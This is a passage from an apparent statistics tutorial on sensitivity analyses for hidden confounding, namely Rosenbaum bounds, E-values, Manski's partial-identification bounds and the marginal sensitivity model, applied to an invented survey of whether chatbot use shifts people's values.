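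The same change does little for a fragile finding. In the invented survey, the person who agrees would have the trait with a probability of 90% and the person who disagrees with a probability of 10%. The two people would then differ in the expected direction in 81% of pairs, in the opposite direction in 1%, and not at all in 18%. The chance that the user is the one who agrees becomes

0.81 × Γ/(1 + Γ) + 0.01 × 1/(1 + Γ) + 0.18 × 0.5.

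This reaches 55.6%, the level at which the finding loses significance, when Γ is 1.32. The original figure was 1.25.

Γ also limits the bias in the worst pair, which can be far from typical. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) notes that one person certain to receive the treatment would make the true Γ infinite. An employee whose job requires AI would be one example. But for yes-or-no outcomes, researchers can interpret Γ as a limit on the average bias across pairs. In the example of religious upbringing, Γ is a little over 2 in pairs with different upbringings and 1 in the others, and the average bias corresponds to a Γ of 1.52. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) offers another solution, which limits the bias in most pairs and leaves the rest unrestricted.

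The calculation can be too optimistic because it assumes exact matching. *Reconciling Overt Bias and Hidden Bias in Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) points out that Γ also has to cover measured differences that remain after matching. These can be large when age bands are as wide as those in the invented survey. In Pew Research Center's data, the odds of using chatbots are 2.4 times as high among people aged 50 to 64 as among those 65 and over. A pair with one person from each group would exceed a Γ of 1.25 even without an unmeasured confounder.

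### Misreadings, and findings of no effect

The calculation shows how much hidden bias a finding can withstand, but not how much there is. A finding that withstands a Γ of 2 is still open to doubt if the real bias could be 3, and if the groups are truly alike, a finding may be correct even though it withstands only 1.2. Some researchers therefore make a mistake when they treat a Γ of 2 as a pass mark. The Chinese study of internet use describes it as a common threshold for claiming that a study is free of hidden bias, and *Intergenerational Support and Second-Child Fertility Intention in the Chinese Sandwich Generation* takes a value below 2 as a sign that unobserved variables are a more serious problem.

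A high Γ also doesn't mean that the estimated effect is the right size. In Eckles and Bakshy's Facebook study, the estimate adjusted for age and gender was more than three times the experimental result. With so many observations, a matched analysis would still have withstood a very large Γ. It would have correctly shown that seeing a friend's post had some effect, but it would have overstated that effect.

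The calculations so far test the hypothesis that AI changed nobody's answer. They don't help when a study finds no significant difference, because hidden bias can hide a real effect as well as produce a false one. If AI users were more traditional than non-users beforehand, and AI then made them less so, the two groups could end up giving the same answers.

To support a claim of no important effect, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide what counts as important, such as half a point on a values scale, and then test whether the data rule out an effect at least that large in either direction. They repeat the test at higher values of Γ, assuming that the worst-case confounder is hiding an effect. The May 2026 study by Perlis and colleagues, for example, rules out an increase of a full point on the depression scale only at a Γ of 1. If frequent AI users were already more likely than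 other people to recover, the true effect could be larger than the study's confidence interval allows.

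## E-values

Rosenbaum bounds require matched data, and Γ alone describes only a confounder's link with AI use. An E-value works for any adjusted comparison, including a weighted one, and covers the link with the outcome as well. It is the smallest strength, as a risk ratio, that a confounder would need with both AI use and the outcome to explain an association away. (Statisticians also use the name "e-value" for an unrelated measure of evidence against a hypothesis, which Clerico presents as a more flexible counterpart to the p-value.)

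A risk ratio is one group's percentage divided by another's. In the invented survey, 60% of users agree with the item, compared with 50% of non-users after weighting for age. The adjusted risk ratio is therefore 60/50, or 1.20.

### The most that a confounder can do

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe a confounder with two risk ratios. RR₁ is how many times as common a trait is among users as among non-users with the same measured characteristics. RR₂ is how many times as likely people with the trait are to agree with the item as people without it. If the trait has more than two levels, RR₁ is the ratio for the level that is most over-represented among users, and RR₂ compares the levels with the highest and lowest agreement. Ding and VanderWeele proved that such a confounder can inflate the observed risk ratio by at most

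B = RR₁RR₂ / (RR₁ + RR₂ − 1),

which they call the bounding factor.

In the religious upbringing example, growing up without religion is 1.5 times as common among users (75% against 50%), and people under 50 who grew up that way are 2.1 times as likely to agree (76% against 36%). These ratios give a bounding factor of 1.21. The actual inflation in that age group is 66/56, or 1.18, just under the limit.

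The proof begins by reducing every confounder to a yes-or-no trait. Someone whose chance of agreeing is halfway between the lowest and the highest counts as half a person with the trait and half a person without it. This leaves average agreement unchanged, and the trait is still at most RR₁ times as common among users as among non-users. If a share w of users have the trait, at least w/RR₁ of non-users have it too. Without AI, the ratio of users' agreement to non-users' agreement would then be at most

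(1 + (RR₂ − 1)w) / (1 + (RR₂ − 1)w/RR₁).

This fraction grows as w grows, so it is largest when every user has the trait. Setting w to 1 gives the bounding factor.

B is smaller than both RR₁ and RR₂ (unless one of them is 1), because a confounder causes bias only through both links together. The proof holds for any number of confounders, so the "trait" can be a combination of upbringing, personality and income, as long as the two ratios describe the whole combination.

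The formula gives a lower limit on the effect on users. In the invented survey, the effect is at least 60% − 50% × B. If no confounder has a ratio above 1.5 with either AI use or agreement, B is at most 1.125, and AI raised users' agreement by at least 3.75 percentage points.

The idea goes back to the debate over smoking and lung cancer, when the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause people both to smoke and to develop the disease. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that, to explain the association, both of the gene's ratios would have to be at least as large as the observed risk ratio, which was 10.73 in one large study. Ding and VanderWeele's condition is harder to meet. A gene with ratios of 10.73 on both sides would have a bounding factor of 5.63, and smokers would still have 1.91 times the risk of nonsmokers after accounting for the gene.

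### From the bounding factor to the E-value

To explain an association away completely, B must be at least as large as the observed risk ratio, RR. Many pairs of RR₁ and RR₂ meet this condition. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduced them to one number by assuming that the two ratios are equal. Calling both of them E gives

E² / (2E − 1) = RR, or E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0.

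The solution above 1 is the E-value:

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

The E-value is about 21 for the smoking study and 1.20 + √(1.20 × 0.20), or 1.69, for the invented survey. The lower limit of the survey's 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio is about 1.09, which has an E-value of about 1.41. A confounder with risk ratios of 1.41 with both AI use and the outcome could make the finding lose statistical significance, and one with risk ratios of 1.69 could remove the gap. If the confidence interval already includes 1, its E-value is 1, because no confounding is needed to make the finding non-significant.

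The figure of 1.69 comes from an unusual worst case in which every user has the trait, as do 59% of non-users. Among people with the trait, 60% agree with the item, compared with 35.5% of people without it. Average agreement is then 60% among users and 50% among non-users, although AI has no effect. A rarer trait with the same two ratios would explain much less of this gap. If 10% of users and 5.9% of non-users had it, it would account for only about 1.4 of the 10 points. Other methods can give tighter limits. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) proposes one for yes-or-no outcomes that also requires researchers to specify one fewer quantity.

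Researchers can also calculate an E-value for reducing an effect to a size other than zero. Halving the effect on users to 5 points requires a bounding factor of 55/50, or 1.10, which gives an E-value of 1.43. The same approach works for findings of no effect. VanderWeele and Ding cite a study of antidepressants in pregnancy and heart defects in infants that found a risk ratio of 1.06, with a confidence interval that included 1. A confounder associated with both antidepressant use and heart defects by risk ratios of 1.5 each could have reduced a true risk ratio of 1.20 to the one observed.

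### Why a higher E-value can come from a worse analysis

Before adjustment for age, the risk ratio in the invented survey is 60/42, or 1.43, and its E-value is 2.21. Adjusting for age lowers the E-value to 1.69, even though it makes the comparison fairer. Each E-value measures the strength a confounder would need beyond whatever the researchers have already adjusted for, so the two figures measure different things. A confounder with risk ratios of 1.69 is easy to imagine in a survey that adjusted only for age, but would be much harder to find in one that had also adjusted for education, politics, religion and personality.

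The E-value also depends on which answer researchers count. In the invented survey, 40% of users and 50% of non-users disagree with the item, a risk ratio of 0.8. For ratios below 1, researchers use the inverse, here 1.25, which gives an E-value of 1.81, compared with 1.69 for agreement. When the outcome is common (above about 15%) and a study reports an odds ratio, VanderWeele and Ding suggest using its square root as an approximate risk ratio. The odds ratio here is 1.5 for agreement and the inverse of that for disagreement, so the E-value is 1.75 for either answer. Researchers should therefore choose the measure before they see the results and give little weight to differences in the second decimal place.

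The square-root rule gives E-values for two earlier findings, neither of which concerns values. In the January 2026 study by Perlis and colleagues, the odds ratio of 1.29 for depression among daily AI users has an E-value of about 1.5 (about 1.35 for the lower confidence limit). The gap in optimism about AI that Rafe and Das found has an E-value of about 1.9. People who already expected good things from AI in 2021 could well have been twice as common among later users and more than twice as likely to be optimistic in 2024.

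### Scores on a values scale

When the outcome is a score, researchers first have to convert the difference between the groups into an approximate risk ratio. With d for the difference between users and non-users in standard deviations, VanderWeele and Ding's conversion is

RR ≈ exp(0.91d),

with a 95% confidence interval from exp(0.91d − 1.78s) to exp(0.91d + 1.78s), where s is the standard error of d. The conversion treats a score as if researchers had split it into "high" and "low", and it works best when scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

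| Difference in scores (d) | Approximate risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 2.53 |

A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is small, but its E-value of 1.42 may look reassuring. The E-value falls slowly as an association shrinks because the bias depends on roughly the product of two links, the confounder's link to AI use and its link to the score. A confounder that is 42% more common among users and makes a high score 42% more likely produces a bias of only about 10%. Even a gap of one percentage point in the invented survey, 51% against 50%, would have an E-value of 1.16.

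The E-value for the confidence limit is useful because it accounts for sampling error, which the E-value for the estimate ignores. With 1,000 users and 1,000 equally weighted non-users, the standard error of d is about 0.045. For a difference of 0.1, the lower confidence limit converts to a risk ratio of 1.01, which has an E-value of 1.12. As with Γ, a larger survey would raise this value only up to a limit, which here is 1.42, the E-value for the estimate.

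### When a confounder predicts values much better than it predicts AI use

A ratio below the E-value on one side does not make a confounder harmless. If it has a ratio above the E-value on the other side, it may still explain the whole association. For a given RR₂, the smallest RR₁ that is enough is

RR₁ = RR(RR₂ − 1) / (RR₂ − RR).

The table applies this formula to the adjusted risk ratio of 1.20.

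| Ratio with agreement (RR₂) | Ratio with AI use that is enough (RR₁) | Non-users with the trait if every user has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.6 | 28% |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 1.69 | 1.69 | 59% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 9 | 1.23 | 81% |
| No limit | 1.20 | 83% |

Most studies of values fall near the bottom of this table, because people's earlier values predict their present ones far better than they predict AI use. In the earlier example, people who had agreed with the item before AI were nine times as likely to agree now. Among people under 50, earlier agreement was only 1.22 times as common among users as among non-users, but this was enough to explain the whole gap between the two groups. A researcher who compared 1.22 with the E-value of 1.69 would have wrongly concluded that earlier agreement could not explain the gap.

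It is a mistake to read the E-value as a threshold that each link must pass, because a stronger link on one side can make up for a weaker link on the other, as VanderWeele and Ding state. For values, it would be more informative to set RR₂ to how strongly prior values predict current ones, and report the RR₁ that would then be enough to explain away the association. Researchers could estimate RR₂ from any panel that asked people the same questions about their values twice, even if it never asked about AI.

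### The dispute over routine use

VanderWeele and Ding proposed that every observational study of cause and effect report E-values for its estimate and confidence limit, or use another sensitivity analysis. Critics had complained that older methods let researchers make their results look robust by choosing how strong a confounder to assume. Calculating an E-value doesn't require that choice. VanderWeele and Ding set no threshold for a good E-value because they thought the 0.05 threshold for p-values had been harmful.

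Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, objected that calculating E-values automatically may give researchers "an excuse not to think seriously about confounding". They also argued that dozens of unknown confounders could together exceed a large E-value, even if each was weak. Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist, argued in 2020 that a low E-value can make a study look worse than it is, because unmeasured factors are often related to characteristics such as age and sex, and adjusting for those removes much of the bias. Greenland also objected that an E-value contains no information about confounders, since it is calculated from the risk ratio alone.

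The critics have evidence that researchers misuse E-values. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) reviewed 87 papers published up to the end of 2018, which contained 516 E-values. Only 14 papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main conclusions, and only 19 compared their E-values with the strength of confounders expected in their field. The median E-value was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding was unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it was likely, so the size of the E-value seems to have had little influence on their judgement. However, 52 of 69 comparison papers without E-values did not discuss unmeasured confounding.

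VanderWeele, Ding and the statistician Maya Mathur first replied in *Correcting Misinterpretations of the E-Value* (2019) and gave a longer defence in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (2019). In the longer paper they accept that an E-value only restates the risk ratio, but argue that few people can do the conversion in their heads. They compare two imaginary studies that both find a risk ratio of 1.18, with lower confidence limits of 1.04 and 1.12. The E-values for those limits are 1.24 and 1.49, and confounders as strong as 1.49 are rarer. From the risk ratios and limits alone, readers would probably find the two studies equally convincing.

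They also accept that a group of confounders can have very large ratios. Someone young, rich and healthy in a safe country could easily be a fifth as likely to die as someone old, poor and frail in a country at war. They write that if a study has left out that many important characteristics, "it is perhaps time to leave that study data alone".

Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, tested this advice on Swedish records of 288,253 cancer patients. They studied whether patients who had taken certain painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis later. The records included 14 possible confounders. Adjusting for all 14 gave a risk ratio of 1.15, which they treated as the truth. They then pretended that some or all of the 14 were unmeasured.

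Without adjustment, the risk ratio was 1.24, only 7% too high, and its E-value was 1.79. But the 14 confounders together were associated with painkiller use by a true ratio of 9.9 and with the diagnosis by one of 261. With these ratios, the bounding factor gives a lower limit of 0.13 for the true risk ratio, which is almost useless. Adjusting for the five most influential confounders reduced the bias to below 1%, but the lower limit was still only 0.70. It rose above 1 only after adjustment for 11 of the 14.

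The ratios were so large because they compare the most extreme combinations of characteristics, however few people have them. Comparing them with the E-value would not have revealed that the bias was only 7%. An analyst who thought that no confounder could have ratios above 1.79 would underestimate the confounders, and one who saw the ratios of 10 and 261 would overestimate the bias. The example also undermines the advice to abandon a study when its unmeasured confounders could have a ratio of 5. But it doesn't show that bias is usually small, because a dataset with stronger confounding would have given a different result.

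VanderWeele and colleagues had already suggested describing confounders more coarsely as a partial solution. Splitting a characteristic into five or six groups often removes at least 90% of the bias it causes, so researchers could compare the top fifth of people with the bottom fifth instead of the two most extreme individuals. This approach would suit prior values, which a long questionnaire can divide into thousands of combinations. Sjölander and Greenland agree that coarser descriptions would lower the ratios, but doubt that researchers can guess the ratios for coarse versions of characteristics they never measured.

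Both sides accept the mathematics. If all the unmeasured differences between AI users and non-users, taken together, have ratios below 1.69 for their links to both AI use and present values, they cannot explain the whole gap in the invented survey. The critics are right that this doesn't show whether the real ratios are below 1.69, and that a confounder with both ratios above 1.69 may explain only a small part of the gap. Both sides agree that the E-value is most useful when researchers are worried about a single known confounder. A survey of AI and values comes close to this if upbringing, personality and similar influences affect present values mainly through prior values. Even then, the single E-value is a poor guide because prior values have such unequal links to AI use and present values.

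### How researchers report E-values

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that the review by Blum and colleagues found real misuse. They note that 33 of the 87 papers gave an E-value only for the estimate. They also note that when researchers thought their findings were safe from confounding, at least a quarter of the E-values for the confidence limits were 1, which means those findings were not statistically significant. They recommend that researchers always report the E-value for the confidence limit, name the confounders they are worried about, and compare the E-value with the strength of characteristics that they or others have measured. When comparing AI users with non-users, age is an obvious characteristic to start with.

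More recent papers still vary widely in how they use E-values. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology* is the methods paper of the Global Flourishing Study, a large international survey of well-being. It describes calculating E-values for every association between the survey's first and second waves. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes*, a review of a class of diabetes drugs, reports an E-value of 1.63 for its main estimate and 1.16 for the confidence limit. The review calls the second figure only modest and warns against treating an E-value as evidence of causation.

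*Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index and the risk of preeclampsia in advanced maternal age pregnant women* reported E-values of 1.73 and 1.46, nearly the same as the invented survey's, and described its result as "moderately robust". That description would be wrong for the invented survey, because a modest difference in prior values could explain its whole gap. *Impact of Cannabis and Cannabis Legalization on US Atrial Septal Defect Rates* goes further and cites extreme E-values as typical of causal relationships. It compared populations, not individuals, and a strong association between populations can have a very large E-value even if the people who used cannabis were not the ones whose children had heart defects.

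## Partial-identification bounds

Γ and the E-value measure how strong confounding would have to be to overturn a finding. Partial identification instead gives the range of effects that remain possible under stated assumptions. The economist Charles Manski set out the approach in 1990. Researchers replace the answers they cannot observe with the lowest and highest possible ones, then add assumptions to narrow the range.

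### The range with no assumptions

In the invented survey, 60% of users agree that personal freedom should come before tradition. Nobody knows what share of them would have agreed without AI, but it must be between 0% and 100%. The effect of AI on users' agreement is therefore between 60 − 100 = −40 and 60 − 0 = +60 percentage points.

For any yes-or-no item, this range is 100 points wide and includes zero. Surveying more people or measuring more characteristics would not narrow it. The range does not depend on non-users' answers, because without an assumption, those answers cannot be used to infer what users would have said had they not used AI.

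Non-users' answers matter for the average effect on everyone in the survey. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) derives the bounds on this effect step by step for yes-or-no outcomes. The 600 users who agree make up 30% of the sample. If everyone used AI, agreement would be at least 30%, and could reach 80% if every current non-user agreed. If nobody used it, agreement would be between 21% and 71%. The average effect is therefore between −41 and +59 percentage points.

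For scores, researchers substitute the lowest and highest values on the scale for the unknown scores users would have had without AI, as in *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021). If users average 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 6, the average effect of AI use on them is between −1.8 (4.2 − 6) and +3.2 (4.2 − 1).

### Narrowing the range

In *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, Manski and Pepper combined several weak assumptions to study how schooling affects wages. Two of these assumptions also apply to studying how AI use affects values.

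Monotone treatment selection is an assumption about who takes up the treatment. In the invented survey, it means that, without AI, users would still have agreed with the item at least as often as non-users do. At least 42% of users would then have agreed, so the effect is at most 18 points. If the assumption also holds within each age group, at least 56% of younger users and 36% of older users would have agreed. That is at least 50% of all users, so the effect is at most 10 points.

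Monotone treatment response assumes a direction for the effect, here that AI never turns anyone who would have agreed into someone who disagrees. The 40% of users who disagree now would then also have disagreed without AI, so the effect is at least 0.

| Assumption | Users who would have agreed without AI | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | −40 to +60 points |
| Monotone selection | 42% to 100% | −40 to +18 points |
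| Monotone selection within age groups | 50% to 100% | −40 to +10 points |
| Monotone response | 0% to 60% | 0 to +60 points |
| Monotone response, and monotone selection within age groups | 50% to 60% | 0 to +10 points |
| No unmeasured confounding | 50% | +10 points |

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends this kind of reporting, which shows how much each assumption contributes. The table shows that the usual estimate of 10 points depends on replacing "at least 50%" with "exactly 50%".

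The lower limit of 0 comes entirely from the assumption of monotone response, so it is not evidence that AI had an effect. *Partial Identification of Treatment Effects for Generalizability* (2016) proves that this limit cannot be raised without further assumptions, because the data are also consistent with a treatment that affects nobody.

Manski and Pepper also tried assuming that people with higher test scores would, on average, earn at least as much as others with the same schooling. This assumption did little to narrow the ranges alone, but combining it with monotone selection and monotone response made them fairly narrow. Similarly assuming that younger people agree more often would not narrow the ranges in the invented survey, because the assumptions in the fifth row already imply that between 56% and 66% of younger users would have agreed without AI, compared with 36% to 46% of older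 users.

Manski describes the trade-off as a law: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." Whether the narrower ranges are useful depends on how believable the assumptions are when applied to people's values.

### Do these assumptions hold for values?

Some evidence supports monotone selection for the invented survey's item. Angrisani and colleagues found that AI users were more open to experience, which is related to putting freedom before tradition. But some people may refuse AI because they value independent thought, and the German survey found little difference between users and non-users on self-direction or tradition.

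A mistake about the direction of selection could produce a confident but false conclusion. Under the original assumption, the effect is at most 10 points. But if users would have agreed less often than non-users of the same age even without AI, the same answers imply an effect of more than 10 points.

The direction probably also differs from one value to another:

| Value | Who may have held it more strongly before using AI | What the gap between similar users and non-users provides |
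|---|---|---|
| Stimulation, hedonism and power | Users, judging by the German survey | An upper limit on the effect |
| Conformity | Non-users, judging by the German survey | A lower limit on the effect |
| Self-direction and tradition | Unclear | Neither limit |
| Universalism and benevolence | Unclear, since ethical objections to AI and political leaning may work in opposite directions | Neither limit |

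Most of the differences in the German survey probably predate ChatGPT, but answers collected before people used AI would be better evidence. In the earlier example with prior values, a larger share of younger users than of younger non-users had agreed beforehand, which would support monotone selection in that age group.

Monotone response is harder to defend. More schooling rarely lowers a person's wages, but we have no similar reason to think AI moves everyone's values in the same direction. Teng and colleagues moved moral judgements in both directions by changing the chatbot's instructions, and Haslberger and colleagues found opposite shifts among men and women. One user might become more traditional after asking a chatbot about religion, and another might become less traditional after asking about living abroad.

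Researchers could assume only that AI does not lower agreement *on average*. This also gives a lower limit of 0 and allows some people's agreement to fall, but it assumes in advance whether AI makes users more or less traditional.

A medical example shows the danger of assuming that a treatment can't do harm. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, describe a 1990 review of observational studies that found strong support for the idea that dietary carotenoids reduce lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene, a carotenoid. People who take vitamins tend to be healthier and better off to begin with, so under monotone selection the apparent benefit would correctly have been an upper limit, and harm would have remained possible.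 Assuming that vitamins never cause cancer would have ruled out the trial's result.

### The marginal sensitivity model

Monotone selection fixes the direction of unmeasured confounding but leaves its size unlimited. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, limits its size and allows either direction. With U for everything relevant that the survey did not record, the model assumes that

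1/Λ ≤ (odds of using AI given X and U) / (odds of using AI given X) ≤ Λ.

If Λ is 1, there is no unmeasured confounding. In the invented survey, people under 50 have a 70% chance of using AI. If Λ is 1.25, knowing everything about one of them could put that person's chance anywhere between 65% and 74%.

The model suits weighted estimates because a non-user's weight, e/(1 − e), is the odds of using AI. If unmeasured factors could multiply or divide those odds by up to Λ, the correct weight could differ from the estimated one by up to the same factor.

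Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, use Bayes' theorem to turn this into a limit on the answers. Without AI, any given answer could be at most Λ times as common among users as among similar non-users, and at least 1/Λ times as common. Suppose a share p of non-users agree with a yes-or-no item. Agreement among similar users without AI can then be at most Λp. Disagreement must be at least (1 − p)/Λ, so agreement can also be at most 1 − (1 − p)/Λ. The upper limit is the smaller of the two:

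highest agreement among users without AI = min{Λp, 1 − (1 − p)/Λ}.

With Λ at 1.25, the calculation for the invented survey is:

- for people under 50, p is 56%, and the limits are 70% and 64.8%, so at most 64.8% of users would have agreed
- for people aged 50 and over, p is 36%, and the limits are 45% and 48.8%, so at most 45% would have agreed

Overall agreement without AI is then at most 0.7 × 64.8% + 0.3 × 45% = 58.9%, so the effect on users is at least 60 − 58.9 = 1.1 points. The lowest possible agreement is the larger of p/Λ and 1 − Λ(1 − p). This gives 40.1% overall, so the effect is at most 60 − 40.1 = 19.9 points.

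| Λ | Range for the effect on users |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points |
| 1.1 | 6 to 14 points |
| 1.25 | 1 to 20 points |
| 1.29 | 0 to 21 points |
| 1.5 | −6 to +27 points |
| 2 | −15 to +35 points |
| 5 | −30 to +50 points |
| No limit | −40 to +60 points |

The model thus gives ranges wider than the usual single estimate but narrower than the range with no assumptions. Its range first includes zero when Λ is about 1.29, so even modest unmeasured confounding could explain the whole gap.

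The data and the assumption are consistent with every effect in the range, so choosing among these effects requires other evidence. A wide range does not mean that AI had no effect or that every effect in the range is equally likely, and the midpoint has no special status. Even a wide range can rule out some effects. For example, AI cannot have lowered agreement by more than 20 points if Λ is 2.5 or less. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes how partial identification can inform decisions when the evidence leaves several possibilities open.

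### Why some published ranges are too wide

Zhao and colleagues made the model practical by finding a fast way to calculate the range. Their method lets each non-user's weight vary separately, between 1/Λ and Λ times its estimated value. In the invented survey, the weighted non-users are equivalent to 500 people who agree and 500 who disagree. With Λ at 1.25, the highest possible agreement among non-users is 61%, reached when these groups count as 625 and 400 people. The lowest possible effect is then −1 point, compared with the +1 point calculated above.

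Dorn and Guo (2021) showed in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* that this method almost always gives too wide a range. In the example, its weights would make the younger non-users count as 736 people, although the survey contains only 700 younger users. An unmeasured trait can make some younger people more likely to use AI and others less likely, but it cannot change the number of younger users in the survey. Adding this restriction gives "sharp" bounds, the narrowest possible without more data or stronger assumptions.

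The difference can change a conclusion. Dorn and Guo applied both methods to the wages of 668 American craftsmen and labourers in 1978. After weighting, union members earned about 26% more than non-members. With Λ at 2, the 90% confidence interval from the sharp method still excluded zero, but the interval from the older method included it. Readers should therefore check which method the researchers used before concluding that a finding is fragile.

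### Better measurements narrow the range

For scores with a bell-shaped distribution, Dorn and Guo give a formula for how far the range extends on either side of the estimate:

margin = ((Λ² − 1)/Λ) × φ(z) × σ.

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, z is the point with a share Λ/(Λ + 1) of the area under that curve to its left, and σ is the standard deviation of scores among people with the same measured characteristics. The margin is 0.18σ when Λ is 1.25 and 0.55σ when Λ is 2.

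Suppose users score 0.2 standard deviations higher than non-users on self-direction. If the measured characteristics explain almost none of the variation in scores, the range first includes zero at a Λ of about 1.29. If they explain three-quarters of it, σ is halved, and the range for the same gap doesn't include zero until Λ reaches about 1.66. Recording prior values therefore helps by removing confounding and by leaving less variation for unmeasured factors to explain. However, adjusting for prior values could also shrink the gap, and unmeasured confounding can more easily account for a smaller gap.

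### How Λ differs from Γ

Γ limits how much the odds of using AI can differ between two people with the same measured characteristics, whereas Λ limits how much one person's odds can differ from the average for people with those characteristics. If one person's odds are 1.25 times the average and another's are the average divided by 1.25, their odds differ by a factor of 1.25², or about 1.56. The same number therefore allows more confounding as a Λ than as a Γ. Zhao and colleagues proved that if any two such people's odds differ by at most a factor of Γ, each person's odds are within a factor of Γ of the average. They also proved that keeping each person's odds within a factor of √Γ of the average guarantees that any two people's odds differ by at most a factor of Γ.

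In the invented survey, bias alone could explain the whole gap at a Γ of 1.52 or a Λ of 1.29. Both figures describe the same fragile finding, but on different scales, so the higher one is not more reassuring. The matched finding lost statistical significance at a Γ of 1.25, which is not comparable with the Λ of 1.29 because only the 1.25 figure allows for sampling error.

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods using data on blood mercury in 234 people who ate a lot of fish and 873 who ate little or none. The matched analysis still found significantly more mercury in the frequent fish eaters at a Γ of 7.39. The weighted analysis did so at a Λ of 2.72 but not at 7.39. The two results are more alike than they first appear, since 7.39 is 2.72².

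The usual calculation with Γ tests the hypothesis that AI use changed nobody's values, while the one with Λ gives a range for the average effect. The average effect could be zero even if AI use made some people more traditional and others less so.

Like Γ, Λ limits only how strongly a confounder is linked to AI use, so the worst case is a confounder that perfectly predicts people's answers. In the earlier examples, prior values and religious upbringing each explain the whole 10-point gap. Prior values correspond to a Λ of 1.42, and upbringing, which predicts present answers less well, corresponds to a Λ of 2. If researchers set Λ at 2 to allow for upbringing, the range is −15 to +35 points, much wider than upbringing alone could produce.

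### Confidence intervals for a range

The ranges in the table don't account for sampling error in the survey percentages, which affects both ends of each range. Zhao and colleagues handle this with a bootstrap, which re-estimates the propensity score and recalculates both ends of the range on many random samples drawn with replacement from the respondents. A 95% confidence interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the lower ends to the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends.

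For the invented survey with Λ at 1.25, allowing for sampling error widens the range of 1 to 20 points to an approximate interval of −3 to 26. The interval first includes zero at a Λ of about 1.14, rather than 1.29, so the finding is considerably more fragile once sampling error is included. A larger survey would bring the interval closer to the range but would not narrow the range itself.

The interval above is meant to contain the whole range in 95% of samples. Dorn and Guo point out that researchers who need to cover only the true effect can use Guido Imbens and Manski's method to get a narrower interval. The true effect cannot be at both ends of a wide range at once, so the interval needs a smaller margin at each end. For the invented survey, the narrower interval runs from about −2.7 to 24.7 points, only slightly tighter than the original −3.4 to 25.7. Researchers should say which kind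 of interval they report.

Bootstrap intervals can be too narrow when some people have extreme propensity scores. Zhao and colleagues tested intervals that should have missed the true range 10% of the time. With 200 people and moderate scores, the intervals missed it 9% to 13% of the time. When some people had almost no chance of being observed, they missed it 14% to 34% of the time. For the effect on users, the corresponding problem arises in groups where almost everyone uses AI, such as the software developers in the weighting example.

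For yes-or-no items, Dorn and colleagues offer a simpler approach that needs no bootstrap. They combine a propensity score model with an outcome model and calculate a standard error for each end of the range. In large samples, the estimated range is valid if either model is correct, although it may be too wide if only the propensity score model is correct. This resembles double robustness but also allows for unmeasured confounding up to the chosen Λ.

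### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work adapts these methods to real surveys. Values questionnaires usually offer several answers, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", and reducing them to yes or no discards information. *Causal inference with ordinal outcomes* (2026) develops bounds for ordered answers under a limit similar to Rosenbaum's Γ. *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025) extends Tan's model to treatments that vary in amount, so researchers could study hours of chatbot use without choosing a threshold to separate users from non-users.

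Averages can hide changes among people with unusually strong or weak values. *A General Approach to Relaxing Unconfoundedness* (Masten, Poirier and Ren, 2025) provides sharp bounds for medians and other points in the distribution. It also shows that several different-looking sensitivity analyses belong to one mathematical family. One limits how far unmeasured factors can change a person's *probability* of treatment, while Tan's model limits the change in the odds. Researchers should not count passing both tests as two independent pieces of evidence for a finding.

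A single Λ may also be unrealistic for some people, especially employees who are required to use AI. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) adds a second number, δ, to handle failures of overlap as well as unmeasured confounding. Suppose overlap fails for 5% of users in the invented survey because they have no comparable non-users, so their answers without AI could be anything. If Λ is 1.25 for everyone else, the range, which was 1 to 20 points, widens to −1 to 22 and includes zero.

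*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) replaces the limit on odds with a limit on the share of the population in which confounding may occur. A share of 0 gives the usual single estimate, and a share of 1 gives Manski's no-assumptions range. Some readers may find it easier to judge a share of people than a ratio of odds.

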